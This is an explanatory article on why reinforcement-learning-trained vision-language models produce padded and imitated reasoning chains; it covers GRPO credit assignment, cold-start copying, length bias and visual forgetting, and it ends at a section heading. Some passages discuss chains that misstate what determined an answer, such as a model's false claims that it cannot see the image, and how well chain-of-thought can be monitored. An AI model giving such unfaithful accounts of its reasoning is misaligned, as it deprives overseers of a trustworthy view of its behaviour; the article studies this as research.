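# Redundant and Pseudo-Reasoning in Vision-Language Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning: Causes, Entropy Monitoring, Length Penalties and Rethinking

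## How vision-language models are trained to reason, and what can be wrong with a reasoning chain

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. It can, for example, find the missing angle in a geometry exercise that a user shows it. Many recent VLMs write out intermediate steps before they answer, called a reasoning chain or chain of thought. Developers train models to produce these chains largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

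This training has raised scores on tests of visual mathematics, but it has also produced reasoning chains with a lot of useless text. Redundant reasoning is the parts of a chain, such as restatements and repeated checks, that could be removed without changing the answer. Pseudo-reasoning is text that imitates the style of reasoning, including phrases such as "wait", without doing the reasoning it appears to do. Overthinking is continuing to reason beyond what the question needs, which uses extra tokens (the word fragments a language model works with) and sometimes reduces accuracy.

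### How an image enters a language model

Most open VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a typical design, and many training experiments start from Qwen2.5-VL. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The connector, a small two-layer network, merges the vectors of four neighbouring patches into one vector of the size the language model uses for text tokens, which is 2,048 numbers in the 3-billion-parameter version and 8,192 in the 72-billion one. An image of 560 by 560 pixels becomes 1,600 patches and then 400 visual tokens.

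*A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the image's patch vectors sit in the language model's context in the same way as word vectors. The model generates text one token at a time, and each new token can draw on the patch vectors, the question and all the text so far. However, nothing in the design forces a particular sentence to draw on the image.

Later models vary the details. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Qwen3.5 was trained on mixed text, images and video from the start, but *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the same basic step of placing visual tokens in the stream of text tokens.

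### Two routes to a reasoning model

Both of the usual training routes come from work on a text-only model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base language model, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Its reasoning chains grew longer during training, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. The chains were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore gave the released model, R1, a cold start before reinforcement learning. A cold start is supervised fine-tuning on example reasoning chains, in which the model learns to reproduce the examples token by token.

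A cold start followed by reinforcement learning has since become the dominant training method, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes its use in a 38-billion-parameter VLM. The Skywork team had an earlier model write reasoning chains for about 20,000 high-school science questions, kept some 12,000 that ended in the right answer, and fine-tuned on those. The team then used reinforcement learning on 15,000 mathematics questions that came with answers but no worked reasoning. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team filtered its cold-start data to remove mathematics problems that a language model could solve without the picture.

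The other route is reinforcement learning alone. In *VL-Rethinker*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL this way on 38,870 questions, without example chains from a stronger model.

Whether a cold start, meaning supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, helps seems to depend on what it teaches. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, found that it lowered performance by 12.7% on average in VLMs that could already follow instructions. The video model in *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) also did worse after a cold start, scoring 64.3 against 71.2 on one of three benchmarks, and its developers blamed low-quality example chains. But a cold start helped the 3-billion-parameter model in *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026), which calls image tools as it reasons. It scored 83.83 on the visual benchmark CVBench with both stages and 75.34 with reinforcement learning alone. This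 model had to learn a strict format for tool calls, and reinforcement learning has little to reward until a model can produce valid calls.

### GRPO step by step

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a text-only model. GRPO scores each rollout, a complete response the model generates during training, against other rollouts for the same question.

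Suppose the model produces eight rollouts for one geometry question. A checker gives 1 to a right final answer and 0 to a wrong one, and two of the eight are right. The group mean is 0.25. With right-or-wrong rewards, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set out, the standard deviation of a group of *G* rollouts with *k* right answers is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, here √12/8 or about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantage:

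$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Each right rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the right rollouts and lowers it for the wrong ones, by maximising

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{G}\right],\qquad L_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big\}$$

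Here *L*ᵢ is the contribution of the *i*-th rollout, *o*ᵢ, and |*o*ᵢ| is its length in tokens. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the rollout was generated. The clip keeps each update small. With ε = 0.2, the setting for Skywork-R1V3, raising the probability of a token in a correct rollout by more than 20% brings no further gain. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, and some teams omit it.

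The factor 1/|*o*ᵢ| averages over the tokens of each rollout, so a token in an 800-token response has a quarter of the weight of one in a 200-token response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the increase in the length of wrong answers from text-only models to this division in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* omits the factor and treats each response as a whole.

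When all eight answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a large text-only problem set. As Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the share of examples with a non-zero advantage fell from about 40% to below 20%.

In this form, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, which is its most important feature for the rest of this subject. The reward depends on the final answer and often on the format (Skywork weights them 0.8 and 0.2), but not on whether a sentence in the middle was needed or true. If the answer is right, a pointless sentence is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

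### Token entropy

Before it produces a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Token entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are. In the notation of *SPINE* (2025), with *s*ₜ for everything that comes before position *t* and π(*v* | *s*ₜ) for the probability of token *v*, it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s_t)\,\log \pi(v \mid s_t)$$

If two tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible, the entropy, using natural logarithms, is ln 2, or 0.69. If one token has a probability of 97% and another 3%, it is about 0.13. The maximum for Qwen2.5-VL, which has a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, is about 11.9.

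At most positions in a reasoning chain, the next token is nearly certain. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), a study of text-only models, found that the 80th percentile of token entropy was 0.672, so four in five tokens had less entropy than a fair coin toss. High-entropy tokens tended to occur where the reasoning could branch. Entropy measures only how spread out the model's probabilities are, so a model can misread a diagram even when its entropy is near zero.

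### Models and benchmarks in the experiments

The training experiments mostly use open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL models with 2 to 7 billion, Skywork-R1V3 started from an InternVL model with 38 billion, and Wang and colleagues used models with 32 and 72 billion. Newer Qwen generations have since overtaken these models, and whether the findings hold for much larger ones is mostly untested. Some of the key results come from text-only models, so they don't cover errors in reading images.

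Five benchmarks recur. Their scores below are percentages, taken from Wang and colleagues for the first two models and from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* for the third.

| Benchmark | Content | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | VL-Rethinker-72B | Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Mixed mathematics over charts, diagrams and photographs | 74.8 | 80.4 | 85.8 |
| MathVerse | Diagram problems in several versions, which move information from the text into the picture | 57.2 | 63.5 | 85.0 |
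| MathVision | Competition problems with figures | 38.1 | 44.9 | 74.6 |
| MMMU | College-level questions from many disciplines | 67.0 | 68.8 | 80.6 |
| Geometry3K | About 3,000 school geometry problems with diagrams, common as training data too | – | – | – |

Small gaps between scores from different papers mean little, because the reported score for the same model can vary. On MMMU, Wang and colleagues measured 67.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, while the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* lists 70.3.

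### Four faults in one geometry question

In this example, a diagram shows a triangle with angles labelled 50° at corner A and 60° at corner B. The question asks for the angle at C, which is 70°. The four chains below are invented, and each has a different fault.

| Fault | Chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant chain | "A is 50° and B is 60°, so C is 180 − 110 = 70°. The angles of a triangle add up to 180°, and A and B take up 110°, which leaves 70°. Again, 180 − 50 − 60 = 70." | 70° |
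| Imitated reflection | "A is 50° and B is 60°, so C is 180 − 110 = 70°. Wait, let me look again. C is 65°." | 65° |
| Misreported image | "A is 60° and B is 50°, so C is 180 − 110 = 70°." | 70° |
| Chain that did not determine the answer | "A is 50° and B is 60°, so C is 180 − 110 = 70°." (In fact the model copied a "70°" that someone had pencilled in the margin.) | 70° |

Everything in the redundant chain is true and follows from the diagram. It is just three times as long as it needs to be.

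The imitated reflection is pseudo-reasoning because there is no new reading of the diagram and no new calculation between "wait" and 65°. It is not redundant, because cutting it would change the answer. Had the chain continued "Yes, 70°" instead, the reflection would have been both imitated and redundant. Chen and colleagues use the term "pseudo reasoning paths" for chains whose style a VLM has copied from a stronger model, and describe them as often long, hesitant and uninformative. A model might recheck something without writing the check down, so the text alone is not enough to tell imitation from real work.

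The third chain swaps the two angles but still reaches the right answer, because their sum is the same either way. It lacks visual grounding, which requires a chain's statements about the image to be both true and drawn from the image. The second condition is needed because, if the written question also gave A as 50°, a model could repeat that value correctly without using the image.

In 47 of 900 MMMU answers, Skywork-R1V3 falsely wrote in its reasoning chain that it could not see the image, although the reasoning that followed showed that it clearly understood the image. Accuracy was 51.1% on those 47 questions and 77.3% on the others. The Skywork team thinks the false statement disrupts the reasoning. That may be right, but harder questions could also both prompt the statement and lower accuracy.

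The last chain is short, correct and true to the diagram, but it misleads readers about where the answer came from. It lacks faithfulness, the degree to which a chain reflects what determined the model's answer. Detecting this requires an intervention, such as erasing the pencilled number to see whether the answer changes, because reading the chain alone cannot reveal it. The section "Whether shorter or revised chains are more faithful" covers such experiments.

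Monitorability, a related but narrower idea, is the degree to which a reader of the chain can detect a given influence on the model's behaviour. If the pencilled number had appeared in the chain, a reader could have spotted its influence even if the rest of the chain had no effect on the answer. Conversely, every influence might be faithfully included in a chain thousands of tokens long, where nobody would notice this one.

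A reward for the final answer cannot separate most of these cases, because three of the four chains end in 70° and earn the same full reward as a faultless chain. Fixing one fault also does not fix the others. For example, banning the word "wait" would leave the swapped angles as they are. If a length penalty, a training reward that depends on how many tokens a response has, trimmed the redundant chain to its first sentence, the result would match the last chain in the table word for word. Whether that shorter chain is faithful would still depend on how the model arrived at 70°.

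## Why training produces padded and imitated reasoning

A reward for the final answer does not penalize useless text, but that does not explain where the text comes from. The possible sources are the example chains that a model copies during a cold start and the reinforcement learning that follows. Most of the evidence on copying comes from VLMs, but the evidence on reinforcement learning is mostly from text-only models. It fits VLMs badly because reinforcement learning alone often does not lengthen a VLM's chains.

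### Copying a teacher that cannot see

Chen and colleagues built VLAA-Thinking, a dataset with 126,413 examples for fine-tuning and 25,195 harder ones for reinforcement learning. They took images and questions from nine existing datasets and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, write a detailed caption for each image. DeepSeek-R1, which accepts only text, then wrote a reasoning chain from the caption and the question. The researchers told R1 to answer as though it were looking at the picture and never to mention a caption. Another OpenAI model replaced any remaining reference to a caption with "the image", and an automatic checker discarded chains with wrong answers.

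In one sample, the question is how many objects remain after subtracting the balls. R1 finds the right answer, three, and continues, "Wait, but I should make sure there are no other balls mentioned." R1 could check this by rereading the caption. A VLM trained to imitate this text learns to write "wait" and then a verdict, but nothing in the fine-tuning requires it to use the picture again. The sample also describes the whole scene a second time before giving the answer, so the VLM learns to restate things too.

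This produces what Chen and colleagues call "pseudo reasoning paths", which can also contain wrong steps. They call the copied reflections "pseudo aha moments" and contrast them with "authentic" ones in models trained only with reinforcement learning. However, their evidence of authenticity is a count of four expressions, including "wait" and "double-check", in models that had never trained on R1's chains. Those models did not copy the phrases from this dataset, but the count does not establish that the phrases helped them reason. Models that used the phrases more did not necessarily score higher.

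The effect of copying on accuracy was large. These are the average scores of Qwen2.5-VL-3B over six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic:

| Fine-tuning data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8 |
| 55,000 chains, all with reflective phrases | 21.3 |
| 25,000 chains | 21.6 |
| 126,000 chains | 12.7 |

Reflective phrases do not seem to be the main problem. Chen and colleagues excluded chains with words such as "wait" and "hmm" from the sets of 25,000 and 126,000, yet the smaller set did as much damage as the 55,000 reflective chains. Across four Qwen models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, copying more examples did more harm, and scores fell by an average of 32% of their starting value with 25,000 examples and 47% with 126,000. The sets differed in more than size, though, because the 25,000 were the examples that the models predicted least well.

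Unfinished answers could account for part of these falls. Chen and colleagues limited each response to 800 tokens at evaluation, and a chain that hits the limit before reaching an answer would normally count as wrong. They did not report how many answers were unfinished or unreadable. On WeMath and DynaMath, two of the six benchmarks, the Qwen2.5-VL models lost up to 97.9% of their score, and results that close to zero look more like missing answers than somewhat worse reasoning. A tight limit can lower the score of a model that writes long chains. According to the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report*, that model scores 76.0% on MMMU with a limit of 16,384 tokens but 61.6% with 1,024, which is worse than the 68.9% it scores with no reasoning chain.

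A similar experiment found much less damage. Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 200,000 reasoning chains that R1 had also written from captions. MathVision fell from 25.6 to 18.8 and MathVista from 68.2 to 66.8, while MathVerse barely changed. The average loss was about 6%, compared with the 52.5% that Chen and colleagues measured for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The data and benchmarks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the evaluation set-up inflated the larger figure. Xiao and colleagues still saw overthinking and repetition in the fine-tuned model's responses.

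Format failures are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the reinforcement learning that Chen and colleagues ran next, a response received no reward if the program could not extract an answer from it. A model first trained to copy 10,000 examples started with an average reward of about 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the same model without that training, so it could evidently produce answers the program could read. But it improved more slowly, finishing at about 0.35 against 0.5 for the other model, and it wrote the longest responses of all the versions they compared.

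Fine-tuning before GRPO also lowered the final scores. The instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 32.5 after GRPO alone and 19.8 when fine-tuning came first. This gap matches the average fall of 12.7% mentioned earlier, if that figure is read as percentage points. The version without instruction tuning fell less, from 30.7 to 25.7. Five thousand fine-tuning examples were enough to hurt Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

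### Reasoning style without transfer

The Skywork team compared the two kinds of training and avoided the token limit by allowing 16,384 tokens per response. The team took two copies of the 38-billion-parameter model after its cold start, then trained one with reinforcement learning on mathematics questions and the other to reproduce mathematics reasoning chains written by the finished Skywork-R1V3.

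| Further training | MathVista (in-domain) | MMMU (out-of-domain) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 68.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 74.5 |
| Fine-tuning on example chains | 75.9 | 65.4 |

Copying achieved most of the gain on mathematics but lowered the score on other subjects. Both models wrote in the same reasoning style, so the style did not show which had learned something that transferred. This supports the view that a model can imitate reasoning without acquiring the skill. It is weaker evidence about padding, because the Skywork team did not measure how much of either model's text was redundant. The team used token entropy at words like "wait" to tell real reasoning from imitation when choosing among saved versions of the model during reinforcement learning.

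Skywork-R1V3's false statements that it cannot see the image are clearer evidence of copying. The Skywork team had already noticed them in R1V2, the earlier model that generated the cold-start chains. R1V2 attached a vision encoder to QwQ-32B, a text-only reasoning model for which "I can't see the image" would have been true. The sentence presumably passed from QwQ to R1V2 and then to R1V3, even though the team used a reward model and GPT-4o to filter out rambling examples. Reinforcement learning did not remove it either.

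Imitation is still useful. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) compared text-only models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They drew 256 responses per problem, grouped those with similar wording and counted the groups. Models fine-tuned on example chains produced more distinct correct responses than their base models, but kept many of the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the number of distinct wrong responses but also removed some correct ones. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that it makes sense to fine-tune first, to add new solutions, and then use reinforcement learning to remove wrong ones.

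That conclusion may well hold when the student and teacher are both text-only, because they receive the same information. This isn't the case when a VLM copies a teacher that has read only a caption. The measure also relies on overlapping strings of characters, so two responses with the same solution can count as distinct because their padding differs.

### A reward that ignores length

Other explanations attribute the problem to reinforcement learning itself. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that any reward based only on the answer makes overthinking optimal, whatever the base model, data or algorithm.

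In their mathematical model, a problem requires *K* successful steps. At each point, the reasoner can attempt a step, which succeeds with a fixed probability *p*. It can also idle, which represents restatements and repeated checks, or stop and answer. The reward is 1 if at least *K* attempts have succeeded when it answers and 0 otherwise, regardless of length. According to the theorem, no policy (a rule for choosing among these moves) with a finite expected stopping time is optimal.

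To prove this, Zhai and colleagues take any policy with a finite expected stopping time and modify it so that, wherever it would have stopped with fewer than *K* successes, it keeps attempting steps until it has *K*. The modified policy succeeds with probability 1. They argue that the original cannot have been optimal because it always has some chance of failure.

But this construction leads to a counterexample, a policy that attempts a step every time and stops at the *K*-th success. It succeeds with probability 1 and needs *K*/*p* attempts on average, which is finite. For *K* = 3 and *p* = 0.5, the average is six. The proof fails because it assumes the number of attempts is independent of their results, which is false for a policy that waits for the *K*-th success.

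The result can be rescued by assuming that the reasoner cannot tell which attempts have succeeded. It then has to choose the number of attempts, *n*, blindly, and its chance of success is

$$P(n)=1-\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\binom{n}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{\,n-j}$$

For the same *K* and *p*, this is 66% after 6 attempts, 94.5% after 10 and 99.98% after 20. Another attempt always helps a little, so without a length penalty there is no best place to stop. On this reading, models overthink because they are not penalised for length and cannot detect when a solution is finished.

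Even with this repair, the theorem does not show that training produces redundant text. The reward doesn't penalize restatements, but it doesn't encourage them either, because idling never raises the chance of success. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, not the one GRPO will reach from a particular starting model. And it assumes a reasoner can never lose progress, although further reasoning can lead a real model from a right answer to a wrong one.

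The paper's measurements are more useful than its theorem. Zhai and colleagues took 1,880 correct chains from four text-only reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, cut each chain off at successive points and made the model answer at each one. Depending on the model and problem set, an average of 61% to 93% of the steps came after the model could answer correctly. When a different model, GPT-4o-mini, read the same truncated chains, the figure was 31% to 60%. Some of this redundancy may reflect easy questions, because the experiment did not test whether the models could answer without any reasoning steps.

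### Credit for text after the answer

GRPO may encourage padding more directly by rewarding everything in a successful response. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies "answer emergence" in text-only models. After each sentence in a reasoning chain, a program extracts a candidate answer and checks it. The answer emerges at the first sentence, *k*\*, where the check succeeds.

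In the redundant triangle chain from the previous section, the answer emerges in the first sentence, and the two restatements follow it. If two of the eight rollouts are right, GRPO gives all three sentences an advantage of +1.73. Leaving out clipping and other details, Wei and colleagues write the average update for a chain τ as

$$g\approx\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A(\tau)}{Z(\tau)}\left(\sum_{s\le k^*}\psi_s+\sum_{s>k^*}\psi_s\right)\right]$$

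Here *A* is the advantage, *Z* is the number of sentences and ψₛ is the change to the model that would make sentence *s* more likely. The first sum covers the text up to the answer and the second covers the text after it. Both sums have the same multiplier.

Shared credit makes padding grow only if padding is more common in right responses than in wrong responses to the same question. If it were equally common in both, the penalties on the wrong responses would tend to cancel the credit. Wei and colleagues found signs of this difference when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. For the same question, successful rollouts repeated their final answer more often than unsuccessful ones. As training went on, words associated with checking became more frequent both before and after the answer emerged.

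The repeated answers are suggestive but not conclusive, because a rollout that finds a solution early has more room to repeat it, while a failing one may reach its answer only at the end. Some of the extra checking, especially before the answer, could also have helped the successful rollouts succeed.

Dynamic Rollout Editing, the remedy that Wei and colleagues propose, gives the text before and after the answer different credit. It works as follows:

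1. Starting from the sentence where the answer emerges, the program adds a "Final Answer" prompt and looks for the first point at which the model can close its reasoning with the same correct answer.
2. It keeps the chain up to that point, deletes the rest and has the model write a new final response.
3. If the new response is correct, the edited version joins the GRPO group with a score of 1. A correct unedited response scores 0 and a wrong one scores −1.
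4. The update ignores the shared opening of the original chain, so that the original's lower score does not penalise the reasoning that found the answer.

A change to GRPO's clipping also lets the model learn from the edited endings, which it would rarely have written itself. The program found an acceptable edit for 87% of rollouts.

On five mathematics, science and code benchmarks, the method cut the reasoning of three Qwen3 models to 72–78% of its original length. Average accuracy rose slightly for the two smaller models (from 71.8 to 72.3 and from 63.6 to 63.9) and fell from 80.8 to 79.8 for the largest. Most of the reasoning removed was text that followed the answer. When Wei and colleagues removed the protection for the shared opening, the model also cut the reasoning before the answer and later lost accuracy. This supports their view that credit and blame spread across a whole response.

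The comparison with other methods is somewhat biased toward editing, because Wei and colleagues stopped training the edited models once their chains were short enough but trained most of the others for a fixed 100 steps. The theory also fits poorly with the results for ordinary GRPO, which shortened the three models' chains to between 91% and 98% of their original length rather than lengthening them. Unlike Qwen3-4B-Base, these models had already learned to write long chains, so credit for text after the answer may matter more while a model is still learning to do so. Editing also depends on answers that a program can check, and Wei and colleagues did not test it on images.

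### Dividing by length

The factor 1/|*o*ᵢ| in the GRPO formula, which averages over the tokens of a response, favours brevity in right answers and length in wrong ones. If two wrong answers of 200 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −1, each token in the short answer receives −1/200, or −0.005, and each token in the long one receives −0.001. The model therefore learns to avoid the short wrong answer more strongly. If two right answers of the same lengths each have an advantage of +1, each token receives +0.005 in the short answer and +0.001 in the long one, so the model reinforces the short answer more strongly.

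Liu and colleagues described this bias in text-only training and found the same division in open-source implementations of PPO, the algorithm that GRPO modifies. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports an experiment in which a simpler training method with the same division led to longer outputs when it used both right and wrong responses than when it used only the right ones.

The measured effect on length is small, at least early in training. *R²PO* (2026) compares a text-only model's answers to 100 school mathematics problems before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right ones stayed at 212. Wrong answers were already much longer before GRPO began, probably because harder questions lead to both longer responses and more errors. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also shows wrong responses running longer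 than right ones under GRPO, but that gap is not in itself evidence that the division caused it.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests that the bias shortens responses when accuracy is high and lengthens them when accuracy is low. It also suggests that the bias has little effect in GRPO, where right and wrong responses roughly balance, and a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. In GSPO, right answers dominate the updates, so responses tend to keep getting shorter.

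Xiao and colleagues saw a matching pattern in a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL. They sorted the Geometry3K questions by how often the model solved each one in eight attempts, then trained separate copies on the easy, medium and hard questions. Training on hard questions made responses much longer, and training on easy ones made them shorter. Overall accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.8% with the hard questions and 43.3% with the easy ones. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference in length to the division by response length. But hard questions may also need more steps, and training on them raised accuracy on the hard test questions from 5.5% to 15.1%, more than the other training sets did. Some of the extra text was therefore probably useful.

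Length normalisation is a poor explanation for redundant reasoning in particular, because redundant chains often end in the right answer, and dividing by length favours shorter responses when the answer is right. It could still contribute indirectly if a model learns to write longer responses on questions it fails and then does the same on questions it can solve.

### Reinforcement learning alone rarely lengthens VLM chains

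If these pressures were strong, VLMs would write longer chains after reinforcement learning even without a cold start. Three teams found that they usually don't. Wang and colleagues report that training on images and text rarely led to longer chains or spontaneous "wait" patterns, which is why they added text that forces the model to rethink. Xiao and colleagues put the change in length for earlier VLMs with reinforcement learning alone at between −20% and +10%. Their own figures for models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B show the contrast with models that first copied example chains:

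| Model | Training | MathVision: tokens | MathVision: accuracy | MathVerse: tokens | MathVerse: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Starting model | 443 | 25.6 | 389 | 46.9 |
| MM-R1 | Reinforcement learning only | 325 | 30.2 | 284 | 49.8 |
| OpenVLThinker | 35,000 examples, then reinforcement learning | 457 | 29.6 | 398 | 47.9 |
| R1-OneVision | 155,000 examples, then reinforcement learning | 693 | 29.9 | 632 | 46.4 |

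R1-OneVision's responses were more than twice as long as MM-R1's and no more accurate. When Xiao and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO themselves, the average length over three benchmarks fell from 340 to 205 tokens, with almost no change in accuracy. The starting lengths may contain an error, because the paper lists identical values for Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four of seven benchmarks, but the comparison between the trained models does not depend on them.

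A cold start does not always lengthen reasoning chains. Curr-ReFT, a 3-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned on 1,500 examples before reinforcement learning, averaged 240 tokens on MathVision, compared with 451 for its starting model. The number and style of the examples probably matter more than whether the model is fine-tuned first.

The Skywork team tried to get long reasoning chains without a cold start by telling the model to put its reasoning between tags. The model's responses did not get longer as the reward rose, no sustained reflection appeared, and training eventually collapsed. After a cold start, both chain length and reward rose steadily during reinforcement learning. The team suspects that ordinary instruction tuning suppresses words such as "wait" and "alternatively", leaving reinforcement learning with nothing to amplify. This would also help explain why text-only base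 models behave differently, since earlier studies reviewed by Matsutani and colleagues found that reinforcement learning strengthens checking and backtracking only in models that already do some of it.

### How much comes from the examples

For open VLMs of this size, the evidence suggests that imitation is the larger source of padding. In the best direct comparison, Chen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the same model with and without copied examples. The version without them wrote the shortest responses and earned the highest reward. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to preserve or amplify existing habits, and the Skywork result shows that the amplification can be substantial after a cold start.

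This judgement is about length more than redundancy, because none of these VLM experiments counted the unnecessary sentences in a chain. Longer chains can also be better. Blocking words such as "wait" and "hmm" in the Skywork team's finished model shortened responses by 18% but lowered accuracy on MMMU from 76.0% to 74.1%, so at least some of that reflection, copied or not, was helping.

Reinforcement learning may still be the original source of much of the copied padding. DeepSeek-R1, which generated the reasoning chains for VLAA-Thinking, was trained with text-only reinforcement learning without a length penalty, the kind of training that had lengthened R1-Zero's chains. Zhai and colleagues make the more general point that a student model fine-tuned on such a teacher's outputs can inherit its verbosity without being trained on the reward that allowed it.

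## How long reasoning loses contact with the image and changes right answers to wrong ones

Useless text wastes tokens in any model, but in a VLM it can also weaken the model's use of the image. The image enters the context once, at the start, while each sentence of reasoning adds more text. As the chain grows, the model relies more on what it has already written and less on the image. Researchers call this visual forgetting. It is one possible cause of harmful overthinking, in which a model that could already have answered correctly keeps reasoning and ends with a wrong answer.

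### How the image loses influence

The model loses contact with the image partly because, for each token it generates, it divides attention weights that add up to 1 among everything in its context. *Look on Demand* (2026) points out that the number of visual tokens stays fixed while the text grows, so the image's share shrinks. If every token had equal weight, an image of 400 tokens with a 100-token question would get 80% of the attention at the start and 20% after 1,500 tokens of reasoning.

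The measured share of attention on the relevant parts of the image also falls in real models, even though they don't spread attention evenly. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) marked the image regions needed to answer 900 questions from three benchmarks, then ran three VLMs on the questions. Attention to those regions fell by 53% to 91% between the start of the reasoning and the end of the answer, depending on the model and benchmark.

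Attention is only indirect evidence of what a model uses, so experiments that change the image are more informative. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (Sun, Sun et al., 2025) removed the image partway through the reasoning chains of QVQ-72B-Preview, an open reasoning VLM, and had the model finish from the text alone. The test used MathVista questions that the model could not answer without the image. Removing the image halfway through lowered accuracy only from 43.1% to 40.9%, while removing it early lowered it by about 20%.

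*ReMAP* (2026) reports a similar test that keeps the reasoning chain fixed and shuffles the image patches. On V*Bench, a benchmark of fine visual detail, shuffling changed the most likely next token at 15.4% of positions early in the chain but only 2.4% late in it.

These results also have a harmless explanation, which is that the model may already have written down what it needs from the image. In the triangle example, once the chain says that A is 50° and B is 60°, the model no longer needs the picture. Not attending to the image matters only if the chain has misread something or omitted a detail that a later step needs. The small loss that Sun and colleagues measured fits this explanation well. Raghu and Pandev also found that the risk depends on the task. Confident answers with little attention to the image were hazardous on tasks that need repeated reference to it, but not on symbolic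 ones.

### Perception errors in longer chains

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, tested whether the later parts of a reasoning chain lower accuracy. They cut the chains of three 7-billion-parameter VLMs at commas, full stops and line breaks, and prompted the model to answer immediately. Accuracy rose early in the chain, levelled off and then declined. On MMStar, a benchmark designed to require the image, and HallusionBench, which includes misleadingly altered images, accuracy ended more than 2 points below its peak, a drop that nearly cancelled the benefit of reasoning.

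Tian and colleagues used GPT-5 to separate perception errors from reasoning errors in the wrong answers of one of the models, Vision-R1. For each wrong answer, they gave GPT-5 the image, the question, the correct answer and the reasoning chain, and had it label the main error. It labeled 55.2% of cases as perception errors, such as misreading a chart, and 33.1% as logic errors. Most of the rest were knowledge errors. When people checked 500 failures, they found more than one type of error in fewer than 20, so asking for a single main error seems reasonable.

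Tian and colleagues call an error recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier cut in its reasoning. They report that 32.35% of perception errors were recoverable, but also that a majority were. The two claims would be consistent if 32.35% were a share of all errors, because 59% of perception errors would then be recoverable.

HallusionBench asks yes-or-no questions, so a wrong final answer counts as recoverable whenever the model gave the opposite answer earlier. The recoverable share was between 4.5% and 8.8% with a single cut, and 15.4% with four cuts combined. These shares overstate the harm, because a model that is guessing gets many chances to be right. The decline of about 2 points from peak accuracy is a better measure of the net effect, since it also counts the answers that later reasoning corrected.

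Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to visual forgetting. In a randomly chosen MathVerse example, attention to the image became negligible within 250 tokens. Showing the image again at four points in the reasoning chain raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points, which is better evidence that forgetting contributes to the decline than the drop in attention is. The section "Triggers that make a model rethink or look again" covers such remedies.

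### Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization

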